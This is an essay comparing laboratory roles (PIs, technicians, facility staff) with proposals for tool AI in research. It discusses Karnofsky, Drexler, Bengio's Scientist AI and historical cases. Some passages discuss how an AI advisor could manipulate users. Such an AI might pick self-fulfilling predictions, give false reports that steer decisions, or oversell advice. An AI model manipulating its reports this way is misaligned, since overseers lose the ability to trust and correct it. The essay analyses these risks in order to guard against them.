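# Principal investigators and technical staff as a model for tool AI in research

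## What does it mean for AI to work like a laboratory's technical staff?

A principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who is responsible for a research project, chooses its aims and directs the people who carry it out. Those people include technical staff, who carry out tasks within aims that someone else has set. They may be technicians, staff of shared facilities such as a sequencing centre, or outside contractors. Several scientists and AI researchers have proposed a similar role for AI, in which it does most of the work of research and a few people still choose its aims. The appeal is partly speed and partly safety, since many of the worst outcomes that researchers fear from advanced AI involve systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

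Suppose a university laboratory studies kidney scarring. Patients with severe scarring have unusually high levels of one protein. The protein may cause the scarring, or the scarring may raise levels of the protein, and the PI decides the question is worth two years and a large part of her grant. She also decides what will count as an answer. If the protein causes the scarring, mice without the gene for it should scar less after a standard injury than littermates that have the gene, and restoring the protein should bring the scarring back. Before anyone has data, she writes down how large a difference would convince her.

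A contract company makes the mice. Her order specifies the gene, the mouse strain, the number of breeding pairs and the proof she wants, a DNA sequence showing the break in the gene. The company decides everything else, including where to cut, how many embryos to inject and what to try when the first batch fails. The technician then runs the colony. He tests each litter to see which pups lack the gene, injures the kidneys in a fixed way, slices and stains the tissue and scores the scars. He uses judgement all day. Pale slides might result from less scarring or from old stain, and a good technician finds out which and repeats the batch without asking anyone. Kidney samples also go to the university's sequencing facility, whose staff measure how active each gene is. They choose the preparation kit, reject degraded samples and rerun whatever fails. The study is better because they do not know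 which tube came from which mouse.

In the fourteenth month, the mice without the protein do have less kidney scarring. But the technician who measures their blood pressure reports that it is also low, and low blood pressure protects kidneys by itself. The PI could add a group of ordinary mice on a blood-pressure drug, drop the protein and study the blood pressure instead, or publish what she has with a warning. Each choice is defensible, and each leads to a different project. The technician may well have an opinion, and the PI may follow it, but the decision is still the PI's.

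The company that produced the mice made dozens of decisions, some technically harder than any the PI made, but none changed the question. Its work was a bounded task, meaning a task for which someone other than the executor sets the aim, limits and test of completion. The PI kept research agency, the power to decide which questions to pursue, when to change course and what counts as an answer. The "director" is whoever sets the goal and the "executor" is whoever does the work, and either can be a human or an AI.

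Tool AI answers or carries out a bounded request and leaves the choice of goals to people. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and chooses the intermediate steps itself. A system can be both, although writers often treat the terms as opposites. The technician chose his own steps for months at a time but did not change the goal. Similarly, an AI that spends a night repairing an analysis script at a scientist's request is both agentic and a tool, because it chooses its own steps toward a goal the scientist set. Much of the disagreement over tool AI in research concerns this mixed case.

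### Six phases of research

Comparing a kidney laboratory with an AI company requires a common way to divide research into parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, offers one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), whose title refers to the US government's catalogue of jobs and their tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks that people perform at leading AI companies, drawn from earlier literature and the researchers' own brainstorming, and sorts them into six categories. The short definitions in the second column below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which used the categories to classify the output of the company's own coding agents. The columns on the kidney project are an adaptation, since Epoch AI's list was written for companies that train models and does not cover work with mice.

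| Phase | In AI research | In the kidney project | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Picking this protein; choosing a course after the blood-pressure result | PI |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The comparison between littermates; the place to cut the gene | PI for the comparison, contractor for the cut |
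| Build | Code and datasets | The mouse line; the record of scar scores | Contractor and technician |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Injury, staining, sequencing | Technician and facility |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Cleaning the measurements; saying what they mean | Facility and technician for the first, PI for the second |
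| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Progress reports; the published paper | Everyone reports, the PI decides what the laboratory claims |

Research agency extends beyond the first row, "decide", to design, where the PI fixed what would count as a test, and analysis, where she has to say whether the test succeeded. An AI system could therefore stay out of "decide" and still take over much of what makes someone a PI by choosing the comparison and judging the result.

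Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, much as a PI works with a long-serving technician. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. The scale measures how much of a task AI performs, not who chose it, so a laboratory could in principle score 5 on every task under "run" with its PI's authority intact. The list describes how people do research now, and Epoch AI's researchers warn that AI might make progress in very different ways, which a list of human tasks would miss.

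### Tool AI from 2012 to 2026

The tool proposal predates the systems it now concerns. In 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to direct, would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such AI would be an agent, and he gave Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

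Karnofsky reduced the difference between agents and tools to a pair of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that also score well on P. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. People still choose P, decide whether to act, and carry out the action.

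Karnofsky's system is more restricted than a technician. It gives advice, as a consultant does, whereas technical staff carry out the experiment, injuring the kidneys and staining the slides. He did allow for the boundary to move. If more data would help, the tool would propose how to collect them, and people could drop particular steps of review once experience in that field had shown that the steps worked as intended. Laboratories treat a new technician in much the same way, expecting him to ask before he orders an antibody at first but letting him order it without asking after a year.

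Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that "show the user a plan" is much easier to say in English than to program. A planner that can generate many explanations needs a rule for choosing among them. If the rule rewards accurate predictions, the system may choose a prediction that comes true because the user reads it. If it rewards good outcomes, a false report that steers the user toward one may score best. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could use the report as a check. An AI might propose a DNA sequence and state that the resulting protein would cure cancer, and the scientists might be unable to confirm even how the protein folds. He also did not think software naturally waits for approval, since cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking, because human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little. He did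 not reject tool AI outright, but he thought that building a safe one would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent. He admitted that he could not yet say precisely what human approval adds.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the proposal much more like a laboratory. He replaced the single powerful machine with a large collection of AI services, each of which performs bounded tasks. Translation was his model case. A translator may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when the text is translated, and broad knowledge doesn't give it any further goal. He applied the same thinking to biomedical research, which he divided among people and institutions with different roles. Some develop techniques and run experiments, others allocate resources and manage projects,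 and physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures have their own parts. Different AI systems could take on different tasks, including management, with no single system told to cure cancer.

Drexler distinguished three ways for people to be involved. Participation means acting inside the research process, where a person may slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching the process closely enough to intervene for safety. He was willing to give up much participation, at least in basic AI research, but wanted people to keep guidance and monitoring. In medicine, he wanted strong human oversight of investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. He would also leave strategic choices to people, since a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well offer them excellent options.

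Drexler also had an answer to the worry about manipulative reports. Suppose advice is worth V to a client who follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability p. A system that maximises results will try to raise p × V, and it can raise p by overselling the advice. A system that maximises V on the assumption that the client follows the advice gains nothing by overselling. This removes one incentive to manipulate, but the client still depends on the system's estimate of V. Drexler conceded that competition among sellers of AI could still reward persuasive systems.

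Drexler bounded the task, whereas Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed changing how the system learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting on it. One component generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities, with its uncertainty stated. Scientists could use the system to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and its designers could also have it estimate the harm another AI's proposed action would do. People would still choose which experiments to pursue, and society would decide how much risk to tolerate. The name is a little misleading, because the system has less power to choose than a PI and less power to act than a technician.

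A more technical version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), places all the probability estimates in a component called the Predictor. Training rewards the Predictor for agreeing with what the evidence supports, and never for the effects of its answers on the world. If the paper's argument holds, this training gives it no preference about what people do next. Ordinary program code that people can inspect surrounds the Predictor and supplies any agency the system needs. That code includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with not answering, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α. The log-odds of an outcome with probability q are log(q/(1 − q)).

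People therefore still have to ask the questions, write the surrounding code, choose α and decide whether to connect the Predictor to something that acts. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent the Predictor from being used inside an agentic system, and their argument does not cover deliberate misuse. The design aims to keep hidden goals out of the Predictor, but it cannot by itself stop a PI from choosing to hand over control of the research.

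By 2026 working scientists were describing AI's role in terms of laboratory jobs. Le Cong, a Stanford biologist and co-founder of the AI projects LabOS and MedOS, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that a fully self-driving laboratory was a bad idea. He would "elevate humans to setting destinations", with scientists framing objectives, setting constraints, interpreting results and governing risks while AI handles the execution. He recommends instructing the AI that any action not explicitly in the protocol needs human approval. Under this arrangement, a university laboratory would consist of a PI and trainees, without much of today's hierarchy. Compared with Karnofsky, Cong leaves people more of the interpretation, which he treats as their duty, but less of the experimental work, which his AI carries out.

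*AI Agents, Language, Deep Learning and the Next Revolution in Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme from particle physicists at China's Institute of High Energy Physics. Scientists define objectives, pose questions, set constraints and interpret outcomes, while AI agents plan and run the analysis. The institute's prototype, Dr. Sai, translates a physicist's request into a specialised language that records what each agent is to do and why, so that a person can trace the decisions afterwards. One agent might manage datasets, another optimise a detector's geometry, and a third evaluate physical hypotheses. The last two tasks go well beyond routine technical work such as staining slides, and the more planning the agents do, the more the scientists' control depends on reading the record.

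At Purdue University, the chemist Gaurav Chopra has gone further by adding an AI manager to direct the agents that carry out experiments. According to Purdue University's *Accelerating scientific and drug discovery in an AI-powered lab*, a researcher types a request, the manager plans the experiment, and lower-level agents operate the individual instruments or supply specialist knowledge. Chopra says that the human sets the path and that the agents "start off as technicians", but he expects them to become scientists in time, helping to plan experiments and develop new workflows.

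OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. By its own measurements, it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026. This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Many of the systems that the laboratory comparison has to cover fall between these two.

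### The argument from the laboratory

These proposals give different reasons for expecting people to keep setting the goals. Karnofsky relied on the structure of software, Drexler on the structure of tasks and the incentives of senior decision makers, Bengio and colleagues on training, and Cong on the need for human judgement about context and risk. The laboratory adds a precedent, because people have long divided research between those who choose the goals and those who carry out the work, with results good enough that they kept doing so. An argument about AI based on this precedent needs six premises.

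1. In laboratories a few people hold research agency. The PI, perhaps with a handful of senior colleagues, chooses the questions and says what counts as an answer, and most of the others involved do not.

2. Executors need little research agency. A technician or a sequencing facility can do excellent work without any say over what the project is for. This is a claim about power and allows executors as much skill and local judgement as the task demands.

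3. The arrangement survives growth. A PI with fifty people and six contractors still directs the research in the sense that a PI with one technician does.

4. AI can fill the executor's place. It can do the building and running, along with the technical parts of design and analysis, and it stays within the request when a different goal would be easier to reach.

5. Directors can judge what comes back. The PI can tell a sound result from a faulty or misleading one, whether by inspecting it, repeating it or testing it against something she already knows.

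6. This stays true when executors are more capable than directors. A sequencing facility already knows more about sequencing than the PI does. The premise extends that to AI executors that are better than she is at everything the project involves, the choice of questions included.

If all six hold, research agency can stay with a few people even when AI does most of the world's research.

The first three premises concern human institutions, and studies of laboratories can test them. The fourth and fifth concern present AI and its users. Only the sixth concerns something with no close human precedent, and safety depends on it most, because the worry is about systems that surpass their overseers. A critic can accept the first five premises and still reject the sixth.

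The conclusion also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that research can produce good science with AI as the executor and people holding research agency. One well-run laboratory, even a small one, would be enough to establish this. The weak version already matters to funders and universities, because it means a scientist can use powerful AI without handing over the project.

The strong claim is that the arrangement is stable and competitive. It is stable if the PI keeps making the decisions as her executors become more numerous and capable, rather than drifting into signing whatever they propose. It is competitive if laboratories that keep a person in charge of the questions can hold their own against laboratories that do not. Suppose the kidney group has a rival whose AI may change the research question overnight, while the PI reviews every such change at a Monday meeting.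 If the reviews catch enough bad ideas, her laboratory loses nothing by waiting. If they mostly delay her work by five days, the grants will go to the rival, and her arrangement will disappear even though it was possible. Drexler expected senior decision makers to keep their authority without necessarily losing ground, because strategy seldom needs machine speed. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues the reverse, on the ground that systems that act for themselves will outperform those that wait.

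## Who decides what in a human laboratory?

The first two premises are that a few people hold research agency and that the people who carry out the work need very little of it. The best historical case for both comes from arithmetic. In the 1790s the French government wanted new trigonometric tables, because the metric system divided the right angle into decimal parts, which made the old tables useless. It gave the job to Gaspard de Prony, who directed the national land survey. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a translation of a lecture from 1824, he recalled accepting the job and then realising he would not live long enough to finish it by the existing methods. He said that in a bookshop he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour, which describes a pin factory, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the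 same way.

De Prony formed three groups. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting values and wrote the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty others filled in the remaining 99 lines by adding and subtracting, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. De Prony asked only that they know those two operations and write legible figures. Some of them took the job as a refuge from revolutionary politics. The workers did every calculation twice as a check. In less than two years they produced about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1 percent came directly from a formula.

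Addition was enough because the workers used the method of differences, which builds a table from the steps between its entries. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the steps are 3, 5, 7, 9, and each step is 2 more than the one before. A worker who starts with the entry 1, the step 3 and the increase 2 can produce every later square without knowing what a square is, by repeatedly adding the step to the last entry and then adding 2 to the step. The differences for logarithms never become exactly constant, but the higher-order differences (differences between differences) barely change over a short stretch of the table. The second group therefore supplied new starting values at regular intervals, and the third group filled in the entries between them by addition.

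The English mathematician Charles Babbage used de Prony's workshop to argue for the calculating engines he spent much of his life trying to build. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he reported that nine-tenths of the third group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. Babbage thought their work was already almost mechanical. To show that a mechanism could do it, he asked readers to imagine three clocks, each of which strikes the number its hand points to when someone pulls its string. Each stroke of the third clock moves the second clock's hand forward one division, and each stroke of the second does the same to the first. If the hands start at 1, 3 and 2 and someone repeatedly pulls the strings in order, the first clock strikes successive square numbers.

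In a letter of 1822 to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage estimated that an engine would cut the number of calculators from 96 to 12. It would also reduce the work of the skilled calculators in the second group. They had supplied a starting value every two hundred entries to spare the people doing the adding, but a machine could add with so little labor that the intervals could be three or four times as long. He expected the mathematicians' work to change too, as they looked for ways of converting formulas into numbers that suited the engine. Replacing the lowest tier would therefore change the jobs above it, but people would still decide which tables to make.

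De Prony's workshop fits the bounded-task picture almost perfectly, but for a reason that rarely applies to experiments. Once the mathematicians had chosen a formula and the second group had calculated the starting values, every remaining entry had one correct value, and any other was a mistake. In an experiment, nobody has a formula that gives the next reading, so if it looks odd, someone has to decide whether to believe it.

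### Boyle's assistants

Assistants have often had to judge what happened in an experiment. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher known for his experiments on air, employed many of them. In *The Invisible Technician*, Shapin (1989) pieced together their work from the few traces they left in Boyle's writings. They tended furnaces, prepared chemicals, worked the air pump and recorded what happened. The pump leaked constantly, so whoever worked it had to judge whether a bladder had swelled or a candle had gone out because of the vacuum or because of a bad seal. Boyle rarely named his assistants in print, and he tended to mention them when something went wrong, such as a glass vessel breaking.

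One assistant, Denis Papin, went much further. He was a French physician who later did early work on steam power, and he came to Boyle in the 1670s with a pump of his own design. He carried out many of the experiments in one of Boyle's later books on air, recorded the results and drafted the text. Boyle said in the preface that some of the inferences were Papin's as well. The book was published as Boyle's, though today Papin would probably be the first author.

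Shapin argues that Boyle counted as the author mainly because of his position, not because he was better at experiments. Boyle controlled the laboratory because he paid for it and chose its programme. He was also a gentleman, the son of an earl, and his contemporaries trusted his word partly because nobody could pay or order him to say anything. A servant depended on his master's wages, so his word counted for less, however good an observer he was. Readers needed Boyle to vouch for the result, and by vouching for it he became its author. It is hard to tell how much the other assistants decided, because most of the evidence comes from Boyle, who employed them.

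### What a protocol leaves out

The ethnographers Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky watched technicians at work for *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994). *Craft Knowledge and the Advancement of Science* (Bovenberg 2023), a dissertation that Barley co-supervised, summarises their findings. Technicians manage an "empirical interface" between the physical world and the scientists' numbers and images. They keep the cells, animals and instruments in working order, and they turn the state of these things into data that other people can use. To do this they combine textbook biology with local skills, such as telling "happy" cells from "unhappy" ones or aligning a flow cytometer, a machine that measures cells as they pass through a laser beam. Few of the scientists they worked for had these skills, so the technicians' knowledge was not just a subset of the scientists' knowledge.

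Much of a technician's skill is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. A protocol may tell a technician to move cells to a new dish when they look healthy, but he learns to recognize healthy cells through practice, which includes ruining some. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied physics laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. Every group that got one working had been in contact with people who already had one. Even with such contact, one experienced builder whom Collins followed needed six months to get from assembled parts to a working laser.

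Most of those six months went on troubleshooting. In *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) describe a two-year study of troubleshooting in two materials science laboratories at an American university. Failures were common and very time-consuming. A researcher would notice a problem, try to make sense of it, look for a cause, try a remedy and start again if it didn't work. Sometimes the researcher ran a small side experiment just to find out what had gone wrong with the main one. The cycle ended when the problem went away or the researcher moved on, and in some cases nobody found the exact cause or even tried to. Researchers did most of this work alone, although those who shared materials and instruments with colleagues solved problems more effectively.

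Protocols leave many decisions to whoever is at the bench. That person has to judge whether a sample is good enough to measure, whether a strange reading comes from the instrument or from nature, which cause to check first and when to stop checking. Woo and Walsh found that people usually suspected their own technique first, and only a handful began by doubting a published method or a collaborator's materials. This is sensible, since beginners make a lot of mistakes, but Woo and Walsh point out that it can delay the discovery that published research is false. A student might spend a year blaming her own technique without telling her PI that the original paper may be wrong.

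The kidney laboratory depended on a decision of this kind. The PI had to choose a new course because the technician told her that the mice without the protein had low blood pressure. If he had assumed that the blood-pressure cuff was faulty and adjusted it until the readings looked normal, he would have stayed within his task and believed he had done it well. But the PI would have published a mistaken explanation without knowing that she had a choice to make. Executors don't need a say in the project's purpose, but they inevitably influence what the director receives as data.

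Neither laboratory in Woo and Walsh's study relied on dedicated technicians, which complicates the laboratory comparison. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates) did the bench work and solved its problems using both formal scientific training and local know-how. Many basic science laboratories at American universities work this way.

### Staff who serve many projects

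The staff of shared facilities fit the comparison better. Bovenberg spent several years studying four academic nanofabrication facilities, where researchers from universities and companies use expensive equipment to build structures too small to see. A user says what her device should do. Staff suggest ways of making it and warn her about conflicts between steps, since a process that perfects one part can spoil another. Each major machine has a "tool owner", a staff member who maintains and repairs it and adjusts it to each user's needs.

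Tool owners usually understand their machines better than users do. Users found it hard to carry a solution from one project to the next because they often knew that a setting had worked but not why. Tool owners could often trace a machine's behaviour to its cause and apply what they learned to different devices. They also worked for the success of the facility and all its users, and had no research programme of their own to promote. This is close to what advocates of tool AI hope for, since tool owners are more expert than the people they serve, handle many projects at once and leave the aims to others.

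Even so, technical staff influence what their users try. When a tool owner gets an old machine to make a feature it has never made before, that feature becomes available to everyone else, and projects nobody would have proposed a year earlier become reasonable. For example, Brian Kobilka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the receptors through which cells respond to hormones, needed X-ray images of crystals that were too small and delicate for the equipment at Argonne National Laboratory. The staff there had not chosen his research question, but they modified the equipment to produce tiny beams that used very little radiation. Kobilka later said that his team could not have determined the structure without the staff, and he made them co-authors.

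### Directing people by doubting them

A PI cannot direct subordinates simply by telling them what to do if they know things she does not. For *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism*, Owen-Smith (2001) spent 11 months in a neuroscience laboratory that studied moths' sense of smell. Its director, whom Owen-Smith calls Jim, had 18 active researchers trained in nine disciplines, from applied mathematics to field ecology, and some of them did work he could not have done himself. Seventeen had doctorates or were working toward them. The only technician ran the system for ordering and tracking supplies.

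Jim controlled the money and the hiring but gave very few orders. One graduate student said he exerted little control even from month to month. He put people on broad topics and let them narrow the topics down. A postdoc with his own fellowship could refuse to work on something. Jim guided the work mostly at Wednesday morning meetings, where people ate muffins, presented early results and answered questions.

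At one meeting Jim's deputy, Frank, described using a fairly new dye to trace nerve connections in the moth's brain. Jim suggested going back to the standard dye. Frank said the standard dye was a nuisance and took six days to spread, and Jim let the matter drop. Some weeks later Caitlin, a graduate student, showed pictures made with the same new dye and defended it on similar grounds. This time Jim kept pressing, saying that the laboratory knew how the standard dye behaved, while the new one might leak out of the structure they wanted to see. Soon afterward Caitlin switched to the standard dye.

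Owen-Smith calls this control through premises. By asking hard questions about some choices and accepting others, Jim taught everyone which problems mattered and how much evidence was enough. He could then leave most choices to them, including many about which problems to work on, because they had learned what he would accept. One weakness is that Jim's questioning tested a person's rank as well as the quality of their work. In the two dye discussions, Frank and Caitlin gave much the same reason, but Frank had seniority and got his way.

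Owen-Smith studied only one laboratory, which was larger and richer than most. Still, his account suggests that the first premise is too simple. Jim held research agency in the sense that he set the limits and decided what would leave the laboratory under his name, but his researchers chose questions every week within those limits. His method also relied on people who cared what he thought of them because their careers depended on his opinion.

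### Vivien Thomas and Alfred Blalock

Sometimes the person with the greater skill has no recognised authority. Vivien Thomas, a Black carpenter from Nashville who was saving for college, began working for Alfred Blalock, a white surgeon at Vanderbilt University, in early 1930. Later that year Thomas's bank failed and he lost his savings. Thomas recounts in his memoir, *Pioneering Research in Surgical Shock and Cardiovascular Surgery* (1985), that he learned to operate on animals, run chemical tests and keep experimental records, and later discovered that Vanderbilt had classified him as a janitor. When Blalock moved to Johns Hopkins in 1941, he brought Thomas with him.

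There the cardiologist Helen Taussig brought them the problem of babies born with heart defects that sent too little blood to the lungs. The defects turned the babies' skin blue and usually killed them young. She thought a surgeon might be able to bring the lungs more blood. Blalock took up the problem, and Thomas worked on it in dogs. He first had to create a similar condition in a healthy animal, then relieve it by joining an artery that normally supplies the arm to one that supplies the lungs. He and Blalock had joined arteries this way years before for a different purpose, but Thomas turned the technique into an operation an animal could survive and adapted the instruments for vessels as small as a baby's.

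In November 1944 Blalock performed the operation on a child for the first time. By most accounts he had done it only once before, on a dog with Thomas assisting, while Thomas had done it many times. At Blalock's request, Thomas stood behind his shoulder, watched the stitches and corrected him when one went in the wrong direction. Blalock and Taussig's 1945 paper on the first three operations did not mention Thomas. Thomas later trained a generation of surgeons in the technique, and Johns Hopkins gave him an honorary doctorate in 1976.

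Of the six phases of research, Taussig and Blalock did the deciding, while Thomas did most of the design, building and running and a good part of the analysis. An advocate of tool AI could cite this as some support. Thomas, the more skilled man, did superb work on a question that others had chosen, and Blalock could judge that work by whether the dogs lived, even though he couldn't match it. Blalock also bore real responsibility for the decision to operate on a child.

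However, the science did not require this arrangement. Thomas had no medical degree, and in a segregated hospital he had no realistic way to get one and lead his own laboratory, so nobody found out what questions he would have chosen. His career is good evidence that an executor can be better than the director at nearly everything in a project and still leave the goals to the director. But racial segregation would have kept research agency from Thomas in any case, so his career is weak evidence that executors defer because they have no use for it.

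### Who conceives, performs and writes

Any one laboratory may not be typical, but contributor statements offer a wider view. Many journals now ask authors to state what each of them did. For years the PLOS journals used five headings: conceiving and designing the experiments, performing them, analysing the data, supplying materials or tools, and writing the paper. Vincent Larivière and colleagues analysed such statements from 87,002 papers in *Contributorship and Division of Labor in Knowledge Production* (2016). Authors divided the work more sharply in medicine than in mathematics, physics or the social sciences. Junior authors were more likely to perform experiments, while senior authors were more likely to conceive them and write the paper. In most fields other than medicine, writing was the most widely shared contribution.

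That looks like a PI with her staff, but the person who leads a project usually works on the data too. In the life sciences, the first author is usually the junior researcher who led the project, and the last author is usually the PI. Woo and Walsh cite an analysis by Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler of almost 80,000 authors in the journal *PLOS ONE*, in which half of all authors and 86 percent of first authors helped produce data.

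Newer contribution statements use CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that separates, for example, supervision from conceptualisation and a first draft from later editing. Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto applied it to 30,054 PLOS papers from 2017 and 2018 in *Investigating the Division of Scientific Labor Using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2021). First authors tended to do the experiments, the analysis and the first draft, while last authors tended to supervise and raise the money. Both often helped conceive the work.

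One author commonly fills in these statements for everyone, and "conceived" does not show who had the final say. A more serious weakness is that the statements cover only authors. They would leave out the company that made the kidney mice, and might leave out the sequencing staff and the technician, so the data miss many of the people who work without research agency. They do capture a large group between PI and technician, mostly students and postdocs, who carry out the work, help to choose its direction and expect to run laboratories one day. A laboratory with one PI and a staff of AI executors would have no obvious place for them to learn how to choose a research direction.

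### Where the rules draw the line

Institutions often need a more precise account of who decided what than laboratories can give. Under US patent law, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, which courts define as forming a "definite and permanent idea" of it in complete and workable form. Someone who only makes the invention and shows that it works, which is called "reduction to practice", is not an inventor, however hard that work was.

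*Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994) shows how far the rule can go. In the mid-1980s, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome thought that AZT, an abandoned cancer compound, might work against HIV. They could not test it on the live virus in human cells, so they sent a sample under a code name to the National Institutes of Health, where government scientists had a suitable line of cells. The drug worked. Makers of generic drugs later argued that the government scientists were co-inventors, which would have weakened the company's patents. The court disagreed for five of the six patents. The company had drafted a patent application before it heard the results, which showed that its scientists had already conceived the invention, even though they had no proof that it would work. The court treated the government scientists' experiment, though decisive, as confirmation of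 the company's idea.

Conception cannot always be separated from reduction to practice. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), which concerned the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cells, the same court ruled that wanting the gene and knowing what it did were not enough to count as conception. Nobody could have a definite idea of the gene before isolating it, so conception and reduction to practice happened together. In fields where researchers cannot describe what they are looking for until they have found it, the law has to treat the idea and the bench work as a single achievement.

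The US Patent and Trademark Office now applies this framework to AI. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) treats AI systems as instruments of human inventors, like laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It replaced guidance from February 2024, which applied the test for joint inventors to determine whether a person had contributed enough to an invention made with AI. Because an instrument cannot be a joint inventor, the new guidance keeps that test only for cases with more than one human. Otherwise, the only requirement it applies is that a person conceived the invention.

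Suppose the PI asks an AI for a drug that reduces kidney scarring, and it returns one molecule and a way to make it. She had a goal, but the definite idea first appeared in the AI's answer. The guidance rules out naming the AI as inventor, and it is doubtful that she conceived the invention. Calling the AI an instrument settles who may receive a patent, but not who or what had the idea. The patent office ordinarily accepts the inventors an applicant names, so in most cases nobody will check who conceived the invention.

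Clinical trials have a different rule because their main concern is harm. ICH E6(R3), the international standard for good clinical practice adopted in January 2025, allows the investigator at a trial site to delegate activities such as drawing blood or recording side effects to other people or companies. She must make sure that they are qualified and oversee them in proportion to the risk to patients and the importance of the data, and she keeps ultimate responsibility for the work. Often she did not choose the research question, because the company sponsoring the trial wrote the protocol. A person can therefore be responsible for research without having chosen its question, much as a PI might one day be responsible for a project that an AI had proposed.

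### Description and convention

The bounded-task picture is right that PIs choose broad programmes, hire people, spend the money and decide what the laboratory claims in public. Boyle and Jim both had these powers, and the people around them could do excellent work without having such powers themselves. On that reading, the first premise is sound if it allows for students and postdocs who have some research agency of their own.

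The picture is much less reliable about judgement. Laboratories call some decisions intellectual and others technical, often according to the status of the person who made the decision. *Labor Out of Place* (Scroggins and Pasquetto, 2020) draws on fifteen years of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, including 483 interviews, to study which work earns credit in sciences that rely on large data sets. Writing papers earns credit, but people often dismiss cleaning and labelling data as not really science, even though no analysis is possible until someone has decided which readings to trust. The same work can also come to be classed differently. In some fields, publishing a data set started to count as a contribution once funders began to require researchers to release their data.

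The second premise therefore needs to be narrower: executors don't need a say over the goal, but they do need judgement about the evidence. De Prony could remove nearly all of that judgement because the work was arithmetic. In the kidney laboratory the technician still needs it, and an AI in his place would also decide which odd readings to dismiss as faults and which to bring to the PI.

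## Does control by one investigator survive as a laboratory grows?

The third premise is that a PI's control survives as her laboratory grows. Jim could question 18 researchers on Wednesday mornings, but he could not have done the same with 180. Output figures alone are not enough to test this premise, since a laboratory may publish more because its PI directs a larger staff well or because her postdocs have started running their own projects. But the figures give a rough idea of how much a PI contributes compared with each person she adds.

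### What each added person contributes

For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker wrote to 2,849 heads of biology groups at British universities and used replies from 398 who had been at the same institution for five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including the PI, and published 22 papers in that time. The largest had 31 people. A group twice the size published only about 48 percent more papers.

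That could mean that PIs of large groups spread themselves too thin. But when Cook and colleagues looked for a slowdown as groups grew, a straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve:

papers in five years ≈ 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the PI)

Each additional member was associated with about 1.9 more papers, whether the group was small or large. The fitted line predicts 10.1 papers for a PI working alone, so the PI counted for about as much as five other people. Output per head falls as groups grow because each group still has only one PI. Postdocs added about 3.5 papers each and PhD students about 1.5. Technicians made no detectable difference, but the average group had only half a technician, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

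Successful PIs also attract people and money, so some of those 1.9 papers may reflect the PI's talent rather than the new member's work. Cook and colleagues cannot tell whether the PI's contribution shrinks in larger groups. The quality of the work, measured by journal impact factor, changed very little with group size, which explained about 2 percent of the variation.

Full staff lists from MIT's biology department give a better view of technicians. Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, matched the lists to publications for 119 PIs between 1966 and 2000. Larger laboratories published more, and postdocs accounted for most of the output. Liu estimated that in an average laboratory, with about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians, one more member was associated with an extra quarter of a publication, and that this gain shrank as laboratories grew (Pipette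 Gazette, *How Big Is Your Lab?*, 2015).

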